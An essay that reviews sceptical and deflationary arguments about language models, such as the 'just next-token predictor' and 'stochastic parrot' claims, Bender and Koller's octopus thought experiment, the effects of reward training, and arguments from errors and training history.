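Many sceptics say that a language model is just autocomplete, or just a next-token predictor, without mentioning Markov chains. Cappelen and Dever call the step from "it is an X" to "it is just an X" a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", in which critics conclude that a system lacks an ability because they can describe its workings in humbler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They add that such an argument can succeed if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the ability.

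Some "just" arguments succeed. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looked for keywords and inserted the user's words into ready-made sentences. "ELIZA is just matching keywords" is a good argument because anyone who reads the program can see that keyword matching accounts for every reply. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar argument about language models, with the added premise that text prediction fully explains what the models do. They object that it begs the question, because the sceptic must either count understanding among the things to be explained, which concedes the point, or leave it out, which assumes the conclusion. The case of ELIZA suggests that leaving it out need not beg the question. We can describe ELIZA's replies neutrally, as words that came out after other words went in, and then find that nothing is left for understanding to explain. Cappelen and Dever have a better objection,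 that nobody knows how to give such an explanation for a large language model, since "it predicts the next token" identifies the model's task but not its method.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrow Aaronson's name for these arguments, "Justaism". They point out that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They claim only that the simplicity of the objective doesn't show that language models lack minds, not that the models have them.

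Scott Alexander's 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares language models with people. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, and according to a theory called predictive coding, they learn by predicting what the senses will report next. Yet someone doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Alexander argues that prediction likewise shaped a language model's internal workings but doesn't describe them. His example is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares this with the line's length by a kind of rotation. This is a good example of a model predicting the next token by an unexpected method. The parallel with people is weaker evidence,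 because it depends on predictive coding being broadly right about the brain, and two systems that learn by prediction may learn very different things.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that later training changes what a language model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to improve it for children, with new colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never adjusted it for that purpose. Language models are more like Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable account of what the models are for, but it doesn't settle whether they understand, because many different mechanisms can serve a purpose, including ELIZA's simple pattern matching.

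### What reward training changes

A more technical objection to the label "next-token predictor" is that much of today's training no longer aims at prediction. Reward training instead makes the tokens in a model's own successful attempts more probable. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) compares the two kinds of training to two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would make, while the other chooses the move most likely to win and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor.

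The difference also affects what the probabilities mean. Suppose 70 percent of the people who discuss a puzzle online give a tempting wrong answer and 30 percent give the right one. A perfectly pre-trained model would assign the right answer a probability of 0.3. Training that rewards right answers pushes that probability towards 1, so it no longer estimates how often people give that answer.

The claim "It only learns what people tend to write next" is therefore false of current models, although Hussain and colleagues note that pre-training still took the vast majority of the data and computing power in 2025. But reward training doesn't by itself make a model something other than a table, because a program can also train a table by reward, raising the entries that led to a win. This works well for a game as small as noughts and crosses. McGoldrick's point is about what a model is trained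 to do, and it leaves open how the model does it.

### Form without meaning

Markov chains don't appear in the best sceptical arguments. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

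Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in, posing as one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk. Then a bear approaches the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and can't give any useful advice.

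This story contains a philosophical claim and a prediction, and the prediction has held up less well. It says that a system that learns from form alone will fail in new situations. Yetman quotes Bender and Koller as writing that such a system "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep responding coherently. The colour experiment counts against this, because the model handled pairings it had almost certainly never seen. The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models learn from web text, which includes a great deal about bears and sticks.

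The philosophical claim is that the octopus's words wouldn't be about bears even if its advice were excellent. Good performance can't refute this claim, for the same reason it can't refute Searle's. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a similar argument about tickling, that people connect the word with a sensation, while a language model can connect it only with other words. Bender adds in lecture slides that babies need interaction to learn a language, and that hearing it on television or radio is not enough.

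Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle and Bender and Koller from their criticism because both name something specific that language models supposedly lack. Bender and Koller's argument concerns training data and would apply to any architecture trained on text alone, but it applies less clearly to a transformer also trained on pictures. Training on code with checkable results also complicates the argument, because the model's reward then depends on what a program does when it runs, not only on how programs usually look. People disagree about whether such contact with the world is enough for meaning, and defenders of grounding would have to specify how much is needed.

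### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, such as their environmental impact and the biases in poorly documented training text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage that describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data. Yetman points out that this description has two readings. It may mean only that the model's output reflects patterns in text, which is true but leaves open how the model produces that output. Or it may mean that the model draws from a table of stored combinations, which the evidence contradicts.

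The paper also denies that language models produce text with any communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader. The denial of a world model is the easiest to test, and Othello-GPT's model of the board shows that it is too strong as a general claim about networks trained on sequences. A model of the reader is plausible too, since developers train chatbots on people's preferences between replies. The denial of intent is much harder to test and remains the most defensible part of the passage.

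Being a next-token predictor is also different from being a parrot, as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note. Real parrots imitate sounds without predicting anything, while a predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" originally described language models, but people have since applied it much more widely. In a close reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates in 2026. In the title of her post, Mitchell rejects the idea that "AI" is a stochastic parrot, which is a broader claim than the original one. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. So the paper's description of language models doesn't automatically apply to a speech recogniser, or to a larger system that combines a language model with a proof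 checker.

Bender's own statements have sometimes been stronger. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that correct output from a language model is "just by chance" and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because an 8 Ball's answers don't depend on the question and such a toy would not have produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A more charitable reading is that pre-training favours likely text and truth is a side effect. That is fair for pre-training, but reward training on checkable problems favours correct answers directly.

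### A cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans suggest a different way to be sceptical. They think the models are a means for people to use information that other people have gathered, like writing, print, libraries and markets. Because the models are not agents, they argue, asking how intelligent the models are is a mistake, much like asking whether a library understands its books, even though libraries have changed the world.

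Shalizi also accepts that language models are Markov models, but his reason for denying that they are agents does not depend on this. He bases the denial on where their information comes from and how people use that information.

This view accounts for novelty better than the idea that models only copy. A market price can summarise what traders know even if no trader had that number in mind, and a language model could likewise produce a new result from what people have written. But the view faces an objection like Cappelen and Dever's about Michael Jordan, because something could be both a cultural technology and an agent. The view fits very well with a chatbot that summarises the literature, and less easily with a system that works on a problem for hours, tests its own ideas and abandons the ones that fail, because libraries don't do these things.

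### Errors as evidence

Sceptics also argue from mistakes that a model which really had an ability would succeed at every task that calls for it, so failures on slightly altered questions suggest that its successes had another cause. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept this argument in principle. For example, a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers.

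A language model's mistake may have a cause other than a lack of understanding. Language models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters, and the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. Other mistakes resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave the same answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died. Similarly, people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark.

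An argument from errors is far stronger when researchers have a definite rival explanation and test it. BERT, a 2018 language model, came close to human performance on a test that required choosing the statement that fitted an argument. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, researchers then noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the right choice. When they removed these clues, BERT's score fell to about chance, which is good evidence that it had not been following the arguments. The miscounted letters in "strawberry" don't support a similar conclusion, because the tokenizer explains them at least as well as a lack of ability would. GPT-4's trouble with shift ciphers is evidence of intermediate strength, because a preference for likely text explains many of its errors but not the unlikely sentences it decoded correctly.

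Whether a machine has an ability also depends on how closely that ability must resemble the human one. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A machine without that discomfort could still have beliefs if the discomfort only accompanies belief in people, but not if it is part of what a belief is. Testing the machine's performance can't show which definition of belief is right.

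### Causal history

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also examine arguments from how a model came to behave as it does. According to some of these arguments, we don't need to mention reasoning or belief, because training on next tokens already explains the behaviour. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one about training is better, and often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be an exercise in both prediction and logic, just as an account of someone's neurons needn't replace an account of their reasons.

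A model's statement that it is in pain is weak evidence of pain, because its training text is full of descriptions of pain and joy. The model would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

An explanation from training can be informative if it specifies what the training favours. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict GPT-4's trouble with unlikely answers, a pattern nobody would have expected from being told only that GPT-4 understands shift ciphers. So Grzankowski and colleagues go too far when they think that, where the explanations do compete, "it was trained to predict the next token" is too uninformative to win because it would account for any output. It doesn't follow that an explanation from training covers everything the model does.

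Other arguments from history hold that the wrong past rules out understanding. For example, a speaker may need to have learned language by sharing thoughts with other people, or a creature may need a body before it can feel pain. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that these requirements are disputed. A sceptic could defend one, but would need a theory of language or consciousness to do so, because the history of a particular model can't establish what understanding requires.

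Under their own position, modest inflationism, people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, though further facts could overturn it. This starting point is weak because people also attributed understanding to ELIZA. The position is more convincing where it relies on undemanding definitions. On one account, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the usual effects of a belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features meet part of that definition, because they represent Texas and replacing them changed the model's answer. But a representation of Texas is not yet a belief that Dallas is in Texas. That belief should affect the model's answers wherever the fact matters, such as in questions about state capitals, taxes or the route to Houston. Researchers could test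 for it by making the same replacement in each case.
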